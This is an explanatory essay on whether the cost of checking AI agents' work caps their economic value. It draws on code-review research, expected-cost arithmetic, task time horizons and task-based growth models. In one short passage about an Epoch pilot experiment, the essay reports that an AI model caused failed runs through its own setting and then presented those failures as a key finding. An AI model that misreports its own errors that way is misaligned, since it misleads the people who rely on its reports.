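# Does the Cost of Verification Cap the Economic Value of Autonomous AI Agents?

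## What verifying an agent's work means, and what a cap would be

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little or no human direction. A person gives it a goal, and it works for minutes or hours and returns finished work, such as a program, a market analysis or a set of reconciled accounts. Verification means finding out whether that work is good enough to use, which somebody usually has to do before relying on it. The verification cost is the time and money this takes, including the time of skilled people. Producing work with agents has quickly become cheap, but people still read and judge at about the same speed as before. This has led to a dispute over whether checking cancels out the savings from delegation, and whether it limits what agents can be worth however capable they become.

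Most of the measured evidence comes from software. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a company's billing system. The agent reads the existing code, edits several files and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that needs approval before it is merged into the main version. A colleague then reads the change and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it, a step called code review. The developer who asked for the fix often cannot approve it alone. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a guide to the code-hosting site's own agent, explains that where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count. One delegated task then takes up two people's attention.

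Many projects are less strict than that. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects, found a recorded review on 71% of the agents' pull requests. AI tools alone did 58% of those reviews, tools and people together did 34%, and people alone did 8%. So only about three in ten agent-written pull requests had a recorded review involving a person. The true share that people checked may be higher, since they can read a change without leaving a comment.

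### What code review is for

Developers review each other's code for other reasons besides finding defects. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft. Finding defects was the first reason for 44% of them, and improving the code (making it more readable or consistent) was the first for 39%. Smaller groups mainly wanted to spread knowledge, keep the team aware of changes, or make sure that no part of the code belonged to only one person. Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors, while 29% proposed improvements to code that already worked.

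Finding defects was a secondary aim of code review at Google from the beginning. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, interviewed the early employee who introduced the practice. That employee wanted above all to force developers to write code that others could understand. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of the code. Reid (2020), in *Modern code review*, a short summary of the Google study, adds two more purposes, accident prevention and gatekeeping, which means that a team guards its code against changes from outside.

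*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) also describes review as a way of distributing responsibility within a team, and points out that a tool can do part of the evaluation but cannot bear responsibility for the result. Many prominent programmers take the same view of their own work with agents. In statements collected in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), Armin Ronacher treats every line as his own responsibility, and Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works, though another developer says he or she no longer reads much code. Reviewers also want a person to take responsibility for the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) concludes that the main difficulty with AI-written pull requests is whether they come with enough evidence that somebody understood them, tested them and will answer for them.

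Code review is bad at finding bugs, its best-known purpose, according to three Microsoft engineers. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half dealt with long-term maintainability. They also reported that developers spent six hours a week reviewing, and that the median wait for a change to get all its approvals was about 24 hours. Comments became less useful once a change touched 20 or more files, which is a problem for reviewing the large changes that agents can produce in minutes.

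The paper's title overstates its findings. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply on the software research blog Entropic Thoughts, correctly objects that 15% is a share of comments and doesn't show how many bugs reviewers catch. If a typical review contained four comments, each with an independent 15% chance of pointing to a defect, about 48% of reviews (1 − 0.85⁴) would flag at least one defect. Calculating how many bugs reviewers miss would require a count of the bugs present before review, which the Microsoft paper doesn't have. The paper is still right that review is expensive and that a good part of the expense goes to something other than finding bugs.

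Some of the time people spend on review teaches them how the system works, so a firm that counts every hour of it as verification will overstate the cost of verification. If the firm drops human review because its tests catch enough bugs, it will save those hours, but people will no longer learn about the system through review.

Understanding the change takes the largest part of a reviewer's effort. The programmers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed called it their main difficulty, and 91% of those surveyed said unfamiliar files take longer to review. Reviewers who could not follow a change often asked its author in person. A reviewer of an agent's pull request can still question the agent or the developer who requested the fix, but that developer may never have worked out why the code is written the way it is.

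### Inspecting, testing and waiting

One way to check a piece of work is to read it. This kind of inspection requires someone with the relevant skill, and it costs more when the work is longer or less familiar.

Testing means running what the agent produced and checking the results. For the billing fix, an automated test might process a hundred invoices and compare the totals with known answers. Each run costs very little, but somebody has to write the tests, and a program can pass them all and still fail on an invoice they didn't include. Starting the tests can also require a person. When GitHub's agent submits a change, GitHub by default doesn't run the project's automated workflows until someone has looked at the change and approved the run, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets.

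The remaining option is to put the work to use and see whether problems appear, such as customers complaining about their bills. This takes no reviewer's time in advance, but a mistake does its damage before anyone learns of it, and for a bridge design or an investment strategy the wait may be years. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) count slow feedback and the limits of human cognition among the things that keep verification costly. They also suggest that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on because users can judge them in seconds. Work without a ready-made test, such as a legal brief, depends more on inspection and waiting than software does, which is one reason to be cautious about applying software results to other trades.

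All these checks can err by passing faulty work or by rejecting sound work. In a hypothetical example, a checker, human or machine, examines 100 pull requests from an agent, of which 20 contain a fault.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker raises an alarm | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Checker lets it pass | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 10 alarms over sound work are false positives. The 5 faulty changes that passed are false negatives. They become escaped errors once in use, a term that also covers bad output nobody checked. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The term also applies to the agent, whose precision is 80% because 80 of its 100 pull requests were sound.

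A reviewer with high precision can still miss many bugs. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. That suggests very high precision, although engineers may not bother to mark the comments they ignore, and a finding that the developer doesn't act on is an effective false positive even if it is correct. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, automated review would have stopped about one in three of the bugs that had earlier caused incidents on claude.ai, which makes the other two thirds false negatives. All of the incident bugs had got past the company's existing checks, so they were probably harder to spot than most.

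Software firms have dealt with cheap machine output of uncertain quality for two decades, since long before coding agents. Static analyzers, which search source code for likely bugs without running it, can produce thousands of alarms overnight at almost no cost, but a skilled person then has to decide which ones are real. Checking those alarms is a smaller version of the problem of checking an agent's work. Google shows analyzer results in its code review tool beside human colleagues' comments, with a "Not useful" button, and repairs or switches off analyzers that collect too many clicks. Sadowski and colleagues found this feedback critical to keeping developers' trust. The parallel is limited because an alarm flags one specific problem in existing code, and a team can ignore it and be no worse off than before, whereas an agent's pull request is the work itself and can be wrong in many ways.

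### Three things a "cap" can mean

When people say that verification caps the value of agents, they may be making any of three claims:

- **(a)** On some tasks, checking costs more than delegation saves.
- **(b)** Reviewers' limited hours set a ceiling on a firm's output.
- **(c)** Human checking capacity limits growth in the whole economy.

The billing fix illustrates claim (a). Suppose the developer could do it by hand in an hour, but describing it to the agent takes ten minutes and checking and repairing the result takes 55. Leaving aside the agent's fee, delegating has lost five minutes. The break-even point, the checking and repair time at which delegating takes as long as doing the job oneself, was 50 minutes. The most direct evidence on (a) comes from trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an agent and time the whole job, including checking and repair. These trials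 also need to count the errors that checking missed, or careless checking will look like a time saving. Because (a) is only about some tasks, a few good examples would be enough to show that it is true. It is more useful to know what share of paid work those tasks make up, and whether that share shrinks as agents improve.

A firm can gain on every task it delegates and still run into (b). Suppose ten developers can each spare six hours a week for review, and each pull request takes half an hour. They can review 120 a week. If their agents submit 300, the other 180 wait in a queue or are merged unread. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that this seldom came up before because writing code took longer than reading it, so experienced engineers could keep up with what their junior colleagues produced. Agents now write code faster than engineers can read it.

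Reports that review has become the slow stage are now common. In March 2026 Anthropic said that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Both sources have a commercial interest, since Anthropic was launching a paid review product and a seller of AI code review sponsored the survey.

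Calling review a bottleneck is also a weaker claim than calling it a ceiling, because every process has a slowest stage. For (b) to hold, a firm's usable output would have to stop rising while its agents' production kept growing, then rise again when the firm added review time. Testing that requires company records of queues, review hours, merged changes and later failures. The failure records are essential because a firm can always merge more by reading less. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. At such a firm, a count of merged pull requests might show no ceiling even as errors missed in review accumulated.

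Claim (c) is the boldest of the three, and Catalini and colleagues state it most fully. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result remains tied to human time. The gap between what agents can do and what people can check therefore widens, and "realized economic value remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". They expect activity to continue past that cap because firms will find it profitable to deploy unchecked work, so measured output will climb while its real usefulness decays. They also think society can raise the cap through better monitoring tools and faster training of experts. An MIT Sloan press release, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), puts the premise more starkly, describing the time a person needs to check AI work as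 "fixed by biology". Biology may fix how fast a person reads, but how much they have to read before trusting a result depends on tests, tools and the agent's record, all of which can change.

The argument for (c) is a theoretical model, and no study of a single firm could confirm it. Even if (b) held at every software company, the economy could still grow by moving agents to work that is quicker to check, or by drawing more people into checking. Economists study such questions with task-based models, which treat production as a set of tasks performed by either people or machines. The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another; when it is below 1, the scarcer input holds output back. Evidence for (c) would be a growing share of working hours and pay going to people who check, across many industries, together with productivity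 rising far more slowly than the cost of machine work falls. The usual output statistics would not be enough, because in the model measured output can grow while unchecked errors accumulate.

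## The arithmetic of one task: when checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a person gives a task to an agent, checks what comes back, and repairs it if it is bad. On average, getting the task done this way costs

cost = *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*r* + (1 − *p*)*mL*

where

- *a* is the cost of using the agent, including the time it takes to write the instructions
- *v* is the cost of checking the output
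- *p* is the chance that the output is good
- *m* is the chance that the check misses a bad output
- *r* is the cost of repairing a bad output
- *L* is the loss from an escaped error

The person pays *a* and *v* every time. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*), the output is bad and the check catches it, which adds the cost of repair. With probability (1 − *p*)*m*, the check misses a bad output, which adds the cost of the damage. Delegation is worthwhile if the expected total is less than *h*, the cost of doing the task oneself.

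Suppose a person could do a task by hand in *h* = 120 minutes. Checking the agent's version takes 30 minutes, repairing a bad one means redoing the task (another 120 minutes), and an undetected error does damage equal to 500 minutes of work. For simplicity, assume the agent is free to run and the check catches every error. If 80% of outputs are good, delegation takes 30 + 0.2 × 120 = 54 minutes on average, which is 2.2 times as fast as doing the task by hand.

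Even a perfect agent would only cut the person's time to 30 minutes, a fourfold gain, because the person would still spend that long checking every output. The maximum gain is *h*/*v*, and only faster checking can raise it.

If the check takes 100 minutes instead of 30, delegation at 80% adds up to 124 minutes, which is longer than the person would take alone. The break-even point is 96 minutes of checking. When repair means starting over, as it does here, delegation saves time if *p* is greater than *v*/*h*. For example, if checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task, the agent must be right more than 25% of the time.

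An agent that never gets a task fully right can still be worth using, because repairing its work often takes less time than starting over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The best two met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its staff, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, so *p* was close to zero. Even so, if the check takes 30 minutes and the repairs take 40, delegating a two-hour task saves 50 minutes.

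A quick check could miss some of the faults. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it.

Real checkers miss errors. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) fitted a similar model to data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI's output. The clinician took 172.5 seconds a case alone and 116.8 with the AI. The clinician was fully right on 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone was fully right on 14. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate rests on a difference of one case, and they offer it only to show how to fit the model. If a checker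 did catch only 9% of errors, delegation in the two-hour example would come to 123 minutes. With a checker who missed half of the bad outputs, it would come to 92 minutes.

The formula is slightly biased in both directions. It leaves out false positives, which make people repair work that was fine. It also leaves out the person's own mistakes, and a 5% chance of a 500-minute mistake would add 25 minutes to *h*.

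### When skipping the check is cheaper

Without a check, the average cost is *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*. A check that catches every error saves *L* − *r* each time the output is bad, so skipping it is cheaper when (1 − *p*)(*L* − *r*) is less than *v*. In the example, catching an error saves 380 minutes and a check takes 30, so skipping the check is cheaper once the agent is right more than about 92% of the time.

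| Chance that the output is good | Cost with a check (minutes) | Cost without a check (minutes) | Gain from the cheaper option | Escaped errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54 | 100 | 2.2 times | 0 |
| 90% | 42 | 50 | 2.9 times | 0 |
| 95% | 36 | 25 | 4.8 times | 5 |
| 99% | 31 | 5 | 24 times | 1 |

So better agents weaken the case for checking each output, and the ceiling of four applies only to people who keep checking. More errors can also get through when the agent improves. A person who checks everything at 90% accuracy catches every error, but if accuracy rises to 95% and the person sensibly stops checking, five bad outputs in every hundred get through.

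The threshold depends heavily on the loss. If an escaped error causes a loss of 5,000 minutes instead of 500, skipping the check makes sense only above about 99.4%. Someone who shares the loss with customers or colleagues will count a smaller *L* and stop checking at a lower threshold.

Huang and colleagues model workers who choose how hard to check, with each extra unit of effort catching fewer errors than the last. Checking can fade out gradually, but workers switch abruptly from doing the work by hand to delegating it. In the model, a more capable AI can also leave the employer worse off, because people who are poor at spotting errors start delegating work they would previously have done themselves.

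### Checking a sample

Checking a random sample of outputs never gives the lowest total time in this arithmetic, because that time is a weighted average of the times for checking everything and checking nothing. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, checking one output in five takes about 27 minutes a task, compared with 25 for checking none and 36 for checking all. It reduces escaped errors only from five per hundred tasks to four.

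The better reason to sample is that nobody knows *p* in advance, though estimating it takes many checks. Suppose a firm checks 100 outputs, which takes 50 hours, and finds five bad ones. The true share of bad outputs could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, a range that includes the 8% threshold for skipping the check. For the task with a 5,000-minute loss, the firm would need nearly 500 checks in a row with no bad outputs to be 95% confident that the agent is reliable enough. A new version of the agent might need a new sample.

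This checking is still worthwhile for repeated work, because 500 half-hour checks spread over 10,000 similar tasks average a minute and a half per task. A one-off task has no similar tasks to spread the time over, so the person must check that output or take the risk of using it unchecked.

It also helps to know which tasks an agent fails. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to agents several times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Its average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on any particular task. A firm that could identify both groups would do the tasks the agent always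 fails by hand and save most of its checking for those the agent sometimes fails.

### Is checking easier than doing?

The ceiling *h*/*v* is high for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that such tasks are everywhere. It takes a team of engineers years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Wei also says that following someone else's data-processing code can be about as much work as writing it, and that some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet invented in a moment would take years to test.

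Preparation can reduce the work of checking. With an answer key, checking a maths problem is trivial, and a good set of test cases saves a programmer from reading the code line by line. Writing tests is most worthwhile when they can be reused to check many solutions.

The general claim that checking is easier than solving gets part of its appeal from the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. The conjecture supports only a weaker claim, that checking can be much easier than solving among problems whose solutions are easy to check. NP is, roughly, the class of such problems, and the conjecture implies that some of them are hard to solve.

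Outside that class, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Security has a similar problem. The website check that Wei describes confirms that the pages load, but confirming that no attacker can get in requires ruling out every possible way in.

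A buyer can refuse work that is hard to judge. If an agent submits a program so tangled that nobody can tell whether it will ever stop running, the buyer can ask for a simpler one. That helps when the work is honest but messy. It doesn't help much when the work looks simple but has a flaw the buyer won't notice, and a sloppy agent can produce such work without intending to deceive.

Much of this disagreement is about how many misses are acceptable. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. If a single missed mistake would be a disaster, the reviewer might have to repeat the whole study. So *v* can vary for the same task. It grows as the acceptable *m* shrinks, and the acceptable *m* depends on *L*.

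Whether to delegate a task depends on how *v* compares with *h*, but this often gets confused with how *v* compares with *a*, the agent's cost. The software researcher Martin Monperrus makes the second comparison when he points out that AI can now generate a paper in minutes, while each submission takes hours of reviewers' time. That is a serious problem for journals, which didn't ask for the papers. But for someone who would need a month to write the paper by hand, a day of checking is short, however quickly the agent wrote it.

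Three tasks show how much the ratio varies.

Wei is plainly right about sudoku. A hard puzzle might take someone half an hour to solve. Checking a solution means confirming that it keeps the printed digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, which takes a minute or two by hand and almost no time by computer. A solution that passes these checks is correct, so *m* is practically zero.

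**A legal brief.** Suppose a brief takes a lawyer 20 hours to write and cites 30 cases. Confirming that the cases exist is quick, but confirming that each one supports the point it is cited for means reading the relevant passages. At perhaps ten minutes a case, that takes five hours. Reviewing the argument takes another two, so the check takes seven hours in total, which limits the speedup from using an AI to just under three times. (These figures are invented, but OpenAI's GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks, includes measured review times.) Even this check would miss a contrary precedent that the brief left out. To find one, the lawyer has to search the case law again, which may have taken up much of the original 20 hours.

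A director can spend an hour reading an agent's plan to enter a new market and have someone check its figures in a day. That will catch arithmetic errors but reveal little about whether entering the market is a good idea. Sales will give some indication in a few years, though nobody will see how the alternatives would have turned out. A plan the director wrote would be just as hard to verify, so the sensible question is whether the agent's plans are better or worse than the director's. A firm makes too few big decisions to learn that from its own results.

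Wei argues that AI is also harder to train on tasks that are harder to check, because training needs a quick and reliable signal of success. If that is right, agents will tend to be least reliable on the tasks that are most expensive to check.

Recent results fit this pattern. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), covers longer and more open-ended tasks than METR's earlier tests did. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can score, while models did worse than people on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The researchers could evidently recognise bad work, and it is often easier to reject a poor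 plan than to be sure that a good-looking one is sound.

### Longer tasks

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR summarises this with a 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an agent succeeds at it half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 16-hour ones. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need tasks about a seventh as long as its 50% horizon, and to succeed 99% of the time, about a seventieth as long. Ord suggested that the chance of failing is constant because long tasks are chains of smaller ones, failing any one of them fails the whole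 task, and agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. Its shape parameter, κ, equals 1 if the rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant half-life after all, and put their κ at around 0.6.

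Suppose someone hopes to skip checking the work of an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the best models at roughly that level in November 2026.

| Reliability needed | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 4.7 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

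METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull does. So nobody can currently work out from a time horizon how long a task an agent can do unchecked. A firm would have to measure that on its own work.

On very long tasks, the falling failure rate makes delegation more worthwhile. If checking takes a quarter of the time the task would take by hand, and repair means starting over, delegation saves time on average as long as the agent succeeds more than a quarter of the time. With a 40-hour horizon, this holds for tasks of up to 80 hours under a constant failure rate and about 127 hours under the Weibull curve.

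All of these figures are probably too generous for ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks. METR's page explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can score, so they take almost no effort to verify. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's measurements are also uncertain. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

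There is much less data on how verification cost grows with length. The cost may hardly grow if a test suite is enough to check the work. If someone has to read everything, it grows at least in proportion to length, and probably faster where distant parts of the work affect one another. Review comments at Microsoft were less useful on large changes, which suggests that *m* rises too.

One remedy is to check a long task in stages, so that later work doesn't build on an early mistake. Suppose a 40-hour task has a 50% chance of success and takes ten hours in total to check. A person who checks only at the end, and redoes the whole task if it failed, spends an average of 30 hours on checking and rework. Checking after each of five eight-hour stages, and redoing only the stages that failed, reduces the average to about 15 hours if the failure rate is constant. Under the Weibull curve the average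 is about 19 hours, because each stage restarts in the early period, when the failure rate is highest.

This assumes that the task divides neatly, and METR deliberately chooses tasks that don't. Dividing a task more finely also stops being worthwhile at some point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Cutting a half-hour task into smaller pieces would therefore do little to make the agent more reliable, and each extra piece would interrupt the person checking again.

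## Economic models: from single tasks to firms and the whole economy

Task-based models extend the arithmetic of one task to a whole economy by assigning each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, credit Joseph Zeira with the first important recent model of this kind, which he used in 1998 to show how automation can shrink workers' share of income as an economy develops. Twenty years later, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added an opposing effect. Automation holds wages down, which makes it profitable to create new tasks that people do better than machines. Checking agents' work could be one of those tasks.

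Acemoglu gets from single tasks to the whole economy with a simple rule:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The rule weights each task by its share of total spending. If agents cut costs by 75% on tasks that make up 20% of that spending, the rule gives a gain of 15%.

A verification cost reduces both the share of tasks affected and the average saving. If checking costs a quarter as much as doing the task by hand on half of those tasks, the saving there drops from 75% to 50%. If checking costs 90% as much on the other half, it costs more than the agent saves, so people keep doing those tasks themselves. The share of tasks affected then falls from 20% to 10%, the average saving from 75% to 50%, and the gain from 15% to 5%.

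Acemoglu's own estimate is far smaller. As Catalini and colleagues report it, AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. Those tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, which also makes them hard to check, so the lower figure probably already includes part of the effect of costly verification. The estimate dates from before agents could do a day's work alone, and both factors are probably larger now. The rule is also an approximation for small changes. When some tasks become almost free, the gain depends on how much the other tasks limit output.

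### Weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which one bad component can ruin a whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so if a product needs ten tasks and each goes right 95% of the time, the product is sound only 60% of the time. Many jobs seem to work this way. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partially works.

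Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2017. They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. On this view, AI can keep improving very fast and still add only modestly to growth in the medium term, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains.

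A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function shows how much a weak link matters. Let *M* be the work that machines produce, *H* the human checking that goes with it, and *Y* the usable output. Each starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, close to one estimate for software work, the function is

1/*Y*³ = *s*/*M*³ + (1 − *s*)/*H*³

where *s* is the weight on the machine input, equal to its share of costs at the start. For any other elasticity σ below 1, the exponent is 1/σ − 1 instead of 3.

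With equal weights and unlimited machine output, the first term on the right disappears, leaving 1/*Y*³ = 1/2, so *Y* is the cube root of 2, or 1.26. Unlimited machine work therefore raises usable output by only 26%, and doubling machine work already raises it by 21%. If the machine input has a weight of 0.9 instead, unlimited machine work raises *Y* to the cube root of 10, or 2.15 times its original level.

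The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. The table gives the highest possible output, as a multiple of the starting level, when machine work is unlimited and human checking stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Machine weight 0.5 | Machine weight 0.9 | Machine weight 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

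Catalini and colleagues argue that even if AI automates 99% of execution, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight will prevent explosive growth. In the right-hand column, an economy with that 1% remaining could be less than five times as large as today's or a million times as large, so knowing that a weak link exists isn't enough to tell how much it limits growth.

The table also assumes that nobody moves from producing to checking. Suppose half of a firm's staff wrote code and half checked it, and agents take over all the writing. If the writers become equally good checkers, *H* doubles and output rises to 2.5 times its old level instead of 1.26 times. If nine in ten staff had been writers, *H* would rise tenfold and output would rise to about 21 times its old level. Similarly, if agents free the ten developers in the earlier example to review for 30 hours a week each instead of six,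 they can review 600 pull requests instead of 120.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, build this shift of attention into Kremer's model. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest. Suppose a consultant has eight hours to draft and check a report, and the quality of each task is the fraction of the eight hours spent on it. Four hours on each gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. If an agent instead drafts the report at 40% quality and the consultant spends all eight hours checking it, the result is 40% × 100%, or 40%, so automation helps even though the agent drafts less well than the consultant did.

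In this model, workers' income can rise under partial automation because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts that only add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces. If checking is the task that remains, skilled checkers should earn more.

Over long periods, though, productivity tends to grow more slowly in work that stays with people. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, preliminary) estimates that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital in the US has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At three points a year, the gap reaches about 80% after 20 years. Reassigning people to checking raises *H* only once, so further increases require people to check faster or machines to take over some of the checking.

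People might also need to check only the cases that an agent finds difficult. In Ide and Talamàs's model, human time is the scarce resource, but experts spend it only on problems that others, including AI agents, have failed to solve. The ten developers with 60 spare hours a week could then support 1,200 pull requests if agents asked for help on one in ten, and 2,400 if they asked on one in 20. The ceiling therefore rises as agents improve, but only if they recognise when they are stuck. If an agent confidently submits a wrong answer instead of asking for help, someone has to find the mistake among the work submitted as finished.

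### Checking a run of steps at once

People also save time by checking several steps together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let the AI pass its result unchecked to another AI step. A chain is a run of AI steps in which a person checks only the final result. In the paper's example, AI finds the data for a business question, analyses it and drafts a report, and a data scientist reads only the report.

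If the result is bad, the AI runs the whole chain again. The expected human time is the time to instruct the AI and check the result once, divided by the chance that every step succeeds. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time and each attempt takes ten minutes of human time, checking each step separately takes 33 minutes on average. Chaining them takes an average of 10/0.9³, or just under 14 minutes.

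This can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person would do better. Say the data scientist can find the data by hand in five minutes, while the AI succeeds 80% of the time. Delegating and checking this step on its own would take 12.5 minutes, so it makes sense to do it by hand. But adding it to a chain that already succeeds 90% of the time raises the expected human time from 11.1 minutes to 13.9. Those 2.8 extra minutes are less than the five it would take by hand, so the AI should do it.

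In this model, more reliable agents need less human checking time per step, even if each check takes just as long. With ten-minute checks and a 90% success rate per step, the best chain is nine or ten steps long and requires 2.9 minutes of human time per step. At 99%, the best chain is about 100 steps long and requires 16 seconds per step. Someone who checked every step separately would save only one minute per step from the same improvement, going from 11.1 minutes to 10.1.

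The order of easy and hard steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs that differ only in this order. Each step takes five minutes by hand or one minute per attempt with AI. Half the steps are easy, and the AI always succeeds on them. On the hard half, it succeeds 10% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, a ten-step job takes 30 minutes. If the easy steps come together, the AI can do them as one chain, and the job takes 26 minutes. For *m* steps, the times are 3*m* and 1 + 5*m*/2 minutes. Preparing a lecture is closer to the grouped job, because research, slides and examples can be done before anyone checks them. Tutoring mixes such work with constant questions to and from the student.

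Another of their examples shows how measuring only hours in a trial can make a saving look like a loss. A skilled worker needs five hours for a step. AI succeeds on one attempt in eight, and each attempt takes an hour of work by someone who earns a fifth as much. Delegation therefore takes eight hours on average instead of five, but costs less than a third as much in wages.

Demirer and colleagues also tested the model against data on which tasks people in different occupations give to AI. The steps AI does tend to be consecutive. Occupations where the steps suited to AI are scattered use AI for fewer of them. Similar steps are more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI also does the neighbouring steps. These patterns fit the theory, but a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and neighbouring steps may go to AI together because they are alike. The data don't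 measure checking time, so they can't show that people form chains to save it.

The model probably understates how much work checking takes. It assumes that a person who checks the last step will notice a failure anywhere in the chain, and that a longer chain takes no longer to check. In Epoch's pilot experiment, a reader of the write-up would have had to go back through the earlier steps to find the faulty text limit. The model also assumes that failures at different steps are independent.

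### A widening gap between doing and checking

Catalini and colleagues' model of the whole economy compares two costs for every task. In the simplest version, these are

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

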